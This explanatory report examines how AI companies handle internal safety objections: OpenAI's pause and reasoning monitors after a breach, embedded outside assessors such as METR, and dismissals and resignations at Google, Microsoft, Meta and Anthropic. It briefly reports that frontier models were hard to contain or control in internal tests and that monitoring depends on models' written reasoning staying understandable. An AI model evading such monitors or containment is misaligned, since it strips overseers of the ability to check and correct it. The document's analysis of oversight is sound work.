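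Those lawmakers wanted the pause to continue until independent oversight existed. OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that this was safe, which left the safety judgment to the company that wanted to resume. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) announced OpenAI's release of two new models. The release doesn't show exactly when the training pause ended, because OpenAI could have trained the models earlier.

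Cancelling a release is a real use of stop authority, and delaying a large training run costs a frontier developer a great deal. These decisions show that OpenAI's leaders can stop when they want to. Outsiders can learn much less from them about whether a worried employee could have forced the leaders to stop.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It now requires software to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in the Astra class, the rule covers all tool use. Mark Chen said the company had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources away from training. These changes deliver much of what the two employees had apparently wanted before the breach, when executives told them the tests had to move fast.

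OpenAI says it is also writing clearer rules on when staff should escalate concerns, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Those rules would directly address the failures of June and July. They would be more convincing if OpenAI published them, because outsiders could then check who has the power to restart a run. A rule that lets on-call staff stop a run is much stronger if the manager responsible for the schedule can't restart it alone.

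The new monitoring works only if a model's written reasoning shows what the model is doing. Balesni says he had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep that reasoning understandable, and the three researchers raised the same issue in their letter. Koch points out that OpenAI's own documentation describes GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor. So OpenAI had dismissed someone who was trying to keep its main safeguard working. It needs other people with the time and standing to do the same work, whether or not the dismissal was justified.

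### Agreements with independent assessors

After the breach, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access to investigate, which critics thought was too short and too limited. The dismissed researchers feared that the company might use their case to end its work with METR or restrict what assessors could see.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works inside the company within an agreed scope and can publish its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The three had feared that OpenAI might end its work with METR, but that work continued under one of these agreements.

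It is harder to say whether the assessors will see enough. A narrow scope could exclude the evaluations where the next problem starts, and a broad definition of confidential information could remove the most useful part of a report. The assessors will also depend on staff to tell them where to look. An employee in Korbak's old position may now hesitate to answer a question that Korbak would have answered at once, even if the agreement allows an answer.

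An employee who thinks a test is unsafe could point one of the assessors to it through an approved channel. This would help staff who want to object, because the assessor's job wouldn't depend on the executive who set the deadline. But as OpenAI describes the agreements, they give assessors access and a right to publish, with no right to stop a launch.

### Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's reply

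David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026).

Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because someone who writes safety reports sees how a company handles bad news before the public does. But it is one person's judgement, and people who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. Several other senior people had recently left. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) reports that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. The company's head of safety left in July during a reorganisation.

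OpenAI gave the head of safety's role to an executive in charge of both research and safety teams, according to Jackson Chen (2026) in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Combining the two could help the teams share information, and the leaders who handled the July incident lacked information that a research team might have given them. But it makes one person responsible for both setting the pace of research and identifying reasons to slow it down. NASA's investigators recommended separating such responsibilities after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

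The pauses, the delay to Astra and the cancelled GPT-6.1 release support OpenAI's claim that it slows down when needed, but they all came after the breach, when regulators, customers and the press were watching. Months before the breach, two employees asked for better monitoring, and executives told them the tests had to move quickly. OpenAI's reply would be much more persuasive if it described a case in which an employee's warning delayed a model before anything had gone wrong.

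## What happened at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic have all held back or restricted an AI product because it might cause harm. They have also overruled reviewers, closed ethics teams or lost staff who objected. Objectors at these firms had very different powers, so comparing the cases gives some idea of what helps. However, outsiders hear about only a small and unrepresentative share of such disputes.

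### Google: Project Maven and the AI principles

In 2017 Google began supplying AI to Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Most employees learned about the work in early 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

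None of the signatories had authority to cancel a contract. But the New York Times had reported on their letter, and Google's rivals were competing to hire machine learning engineers. Google also had little immediate revenue to lose. It told staff the contract was worth about $9 million, though internal emails showed that executives hoped it would lead to far more. On June 1, 2018, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company wouldn't renew it.

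Pichai published a set of AI principles six days later. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) restates them, beginning with the aim that AI should "be socially beneficial". Google also listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

The principles soon affected other decisions. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. In December it said it would not yet sell general-purpose facial recognition. In September 2020, according to a 2021 Reuters investigation, Google's cloud business turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might repeat racial and gender bias.

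The lending decision is the most useful of these examples for a firm like the electricity supplier. The reviewers heard about the project before anyone had built it, and the decision involved no petition or newspaper.

In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) attributes the 2025 update to a newer understanding of AI's opportunities and risks. The Maven protesters had won a policy that lasted almost seven years, but no say in whether Google kept it. By 2026 some DeepMind staff were resigning over military contracts.

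### Google: Timnit Gebru and the launch of Bard

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI research team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they learn from text on the internet. Google was already using such models in its search engine. That November, managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. On December 2 Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

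Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at such short notice. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter, and Pichai apologised for how the company had handled Gebru's departure. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

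Gebru's influence came from publishing research, which managers could control through Google's review process. She wasn't trying to stop a launch. The dispute made the paper far better known, but she didn't get her job back.

In March 2023, Google was hurrying to release Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported that members of the responsible AI group had concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm, and that the group's head, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to release Bard as a limited experiment with extra safeguards and warnings.

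According to Gennai, the ethics team escalated the dispute and executives overrode the team. According to Bloomberg, the head of the ethics team overrode the reviewers, and executives may never have seen the reviewers' conclusion in its original wording. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth, but a rule that objections must reach the decision-maker in the objector's own words would have removed the doubt.

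Google's reviews now have more stages. It reviews models and applications separately, and a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors advises on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence. A Google team carried out more than 350 adversarial exercises in 2025. Google also expands some products language by language and region by region. For its Gemini 3 model, it gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside firms. These steps give people more chances to notice a problem, but Google's description of its reviews includes no example of a launch that reviewers refused.

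### Microsoft's sensitive uses

Microsoft's teams must tell its Office of Responsible AI about any sensitive use. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines a sensitive use as one that could significantly affect people or society. A product qualifies if its use or foreseeable misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A chatbot that sets repayment plans for people in debt might well qualify.

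Microsoft says the team that handles these reviews has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar automation. About a fifth of the systems built for particular customers were in healthcare and life sciences. Microsoft's separate reviews of generative AI products averaged almost ten per working day, so most can't have involved long deliberation. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that match the level of risk.

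Microsoft released some reviewed products in stages. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, went to users of an early-access programme in March 2026 and to everyone else in June. It asks for approval before sensitive actions and refuses requests to evaluate individual employees. Copilot Health opened in May to selected American adults only, because Microsoft had done its earlier research with that group. Developers working on an image generator found that it sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, so they made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.

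Microsoft doesn't make clear whether the reviewers insisted on these careful decisions or the product teams had planned them anyway. Its account of the reviews also omits the number of refusals. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that the company says it has turned down projects. In 2019, for example, its president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft had refused to supply a Californian police force with facial recognition for officers' cars and body cameras. In 2022 the company also began withdrawing software it had been selling as able to detect people's emotions, age and gender from their faces.

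### The closure of Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules, and a separate ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply them. The team had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other teams, leaving seven. It eliminated the rest in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

Casey Newton and Zoë Schiffer of the newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of the 2022 meeting at which an executive explained the first cut. He said the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Former members of the team told Platformer that product teams often didn't know how the Office of Responsible AI's principles applied to their work, and that it had been their job to explain this. They had also warned that an image generator could damage artists' livelihoods,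 and said Microsoft released it in test markets without adopting their remedies.

Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and the central office. That may be true, and the later growth in reviews supports it. Ethics work continued at Microsoft after the closure, which removed specialists who worked directly with designers but left the office that had rules, executive backing and a place in the release process. An ethics team that only gives advice is easier to cut because products can launch without its approval.

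### A safety board that nobody asked

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit papers, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model. After the story appeared, it confirmed that some users had received results from an early version and that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand.

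OpenAI's directors learned about the tests by chance, according to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal. An employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned the tests.

The joint board had more formal power than Google's protesters or Microsoft's ethics and society team. It failed because the people running the tests could start them without its approval. If the release system had required a code from the board before the model could answer users in India, someone would have had to ask the board for it. Kokotajlo also said that after the board found out, it did nothing to stop the wider release. A board in that position has to withdraw a model that already has users, which is harder than refusing to approve it beforehand.

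### Meta's responsible AI team

Meta has split up its central teams more than once. In December 2020 it dissolved the civic integrity team, which worked on election misinformation, and moved its staff into a larger integrity group. Meta said this would spread their expertise. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, later said the decision convinced her that the company wouldn't spend what safety required. In 2021 she gave thousands of internal documents to the press and US regulators.

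Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, founded in 2019, in November 2023. The Information reported that Meta was moving most of the team's members to its generative AI product group and others to the group that ran its AI systems. Business Insider had reported earlier that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate with many colleagues before acting. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI and that the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

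There was a case for the move, since a central team that has to bargain over every change achieves little. But staff who disagreed with their new managers could no longer take the dispute to a central responsible AI team.

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which had allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta removed the examples of such conversations after Reuters asked about them, and said they were mistaken and contrary to its policies.

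The document's history doesn't support blaming this on the dispersal. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist, so people outside the product group had agreed to them. A surviving central team might have objected, or it might have approved them too. Nobody has published a comparison of Meta's products before and after the dispersal, and the company's later automation of risk reviews makes such a comparison harder.

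In June 2023, five months before it split up its Responsible AI team, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. It didn't release the model or its code because of the risk of misuse. The decision shows that Meta's leaders could refuse a release, but not that the team influenced them.

### Releases that Anthropic held back

Anthropic has said that it finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. By the time it released Claude in March 2023, ChatGPT had appeared and other companies had comparable products. The delay therefore had a commercial cost, but Anthropic's own account is the only source for the motive.

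The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is easier to check. Anthropic said it would not offer the model generally because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Microsoft, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better it was at finding them.

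Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which limited what the public could do with it. The delay in public access gave defenders some time, though two months is short for repairing old software. Announcing the restriction was also good publicity, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is advertising how capable it is. That doesn't make the restriction insincere, but it means Anthropic lost less by it than a firm that quietly drops a feature.

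No public evidence suggests that the restriction began with an employee whom executives had tried to ignore. Like OpenAI's pauses, it shows what leaders do when they themselves are worried.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had no power over Anthropic's releases when he resigned in September 2026. He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that his post on X, which said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030, had over 115 million views within about a day.

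Giving up that money makes his sincerity hard to doubt. But four months is a short time to judge a company, and Mills reports that Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China, which sometimes felt excessive, helped people justify pressing on. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and he criticised the industry as much as his employer.

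Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger is senior and would be hard to replace, so his candour is weak evidence that a junior engineer could safely do the same.

That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" and promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation may have added pressure, but the resignation can't have started the work with evaluators, because METR had begun its latest assessment at Anthropic on August 12, almost four weeks earlier.

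### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. The team's six members received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic also encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. This encouragement should reduce the kind of uncertainty that followed OpenAI's dismissal of its contact with METR.

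Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research showed how much the right to redact matters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't be surprising. If the estimate is right, safety staff have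 about half as long to study each advance.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much wider right than the one in the October announcement. METR could still give its main conclusions and list which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable worry for anyone who fears a race.

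Members of the UK Parliament then asked for the missing material, but in a letter of December 4 Anthropic refused to give them the full report or the omitted information. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

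Critics doubt that METR could be a real check on Anthropic in any case. In September, before Anthropic published the terms, SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argued that METR had too few staff and was too close to the company, and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR had. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties couldn't audit the firm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

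METR's reports weaken the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crude. In November, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

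The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR, like OpenAI's assessors, can publish its findings but can't stop a release. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and the regulators can order it to change its practices.

### Doubts about the strongest models

By late November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases,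 and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

The report gives no figure for "many", and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. But if the report is broadly right, silence was not the main problem at these companies by then, because staff had formed a view, their leaders knew about it, and they were openly debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use.

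Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face breach had shown this, so these employees would need a say over training runs and internal use as well as launches.

### What helped the objectors

The cases differ in whether the objector had formal power, an outside audience or skills that the company would struggle to replace.

| Objector | Formal power | Audience and skills | Result |
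|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff opposed to Maven | None | Large audience; scarce skills | Google let the contract lapse and adopted principles, then weakened them in 2025 |
| Google Cloud's reviewers, on lending | Could decline the project | No audience | Google turned the client away |
| Timnit Gebru | None over her own paper | Scarce skills; large audience only afterwards | She lost her job; the paper became famous |
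| Bard's reviewers | Assessed risk; others decided | No audience until after launch | Google launched Bard as an experiment |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team | None | Little audience | Microsoft closed the team |
| Deployment Safety Board | Approval of major releases | No audience | Microsoft ran the tests without asking |
| Jacob Coxon | None | Very large audience; scarce skills | More public pressure; no known release stopped |

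Formal power worked when its holders heard about a project early and their superiors supported them, as at Google Cloud. It failed when a team could go ahead without asking. Bard's reviewers took part in the process but did not have the power to decide.

Public attention helped people who had no formal power, but it doesn't suit every objection. The public can easily understand an objection to military drones, but no newspaper would have covered the arrears instruction in the electricity supplier's chatbot before it had harmed anyone.

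The Maven protesters and Coxon both had an audience and scarce skills, but only the protesters got a specific decision changed. This may be partly because they asked for different things. Google could drop one small contract without losing much, whereas no single company can end a race between several. Numbers probably also mattered. Google could do without Gebru, or thought it could, but not without a large share of the 3,000 people who had signed the letter.

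### Why the public record misleads

When a company stops a product before launch, the public may never hear of it. There are no users to complain, and the company may owe a client confidentiality or not want competitors to know what it was building. Its lawyers may also dislike a document explaining how dangerous the product could have been. Reuters learned about Google's lending decision a year later, and only because reporters were asking about such reviews. Disputes and layoffs are more likely to become public, because people who have lost their jobs often want to explain why and layoffs are hard to hide.

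Suppose a company rightly stops 40 products in a year and launches ten others over a well-founded objection. If outsiders hear about one in 20 of the stops and half of the bad launches, they will know of two stops and five bad launches. They will think the company made the wrong decision in 71% of cases, when the true figure is 20%.

Another omission makes the company look better than it is. If in 100 further cases someone noticed a real danger but kept quiet, and the product launched, outsiders would not hear about them. Counting those cases, the company would have got it wrong in 110 of 150, or 73%, and the public impression would have been about right by accident. Correcting for the launches that were stopped out of public view therefore also requires knowing how many objections were never raised.

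Companies also choose which halted or restricted deployments to publicise. Microsoft's president talked about turning away a police force, and Anthropic announced that it had restricted Mythos. Both accounts are informative, but they may not be representative. Press coverage of failures is also biased towards famous companies and articulate employees, so an unknown insurer could close its ethics team without anyone outside noticing.

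Companies could fix much of this without revealing any product. Google's *Responsible AI* notes that the company has published a report every year since 2019, and Microsoft already counts its reviews. Both could also publish how many products their reviewers refused, delayed or changed, and how often an executive overruled them. These numbers would need careful interpretation because, as with the nurses who reported more drug errors, a rise in refusals might mean that the products were getting worse or the reviewers had become braver. An assessor with access like METR's could help determine which by reading a random sample of closed cases, including some in which nobody objected.
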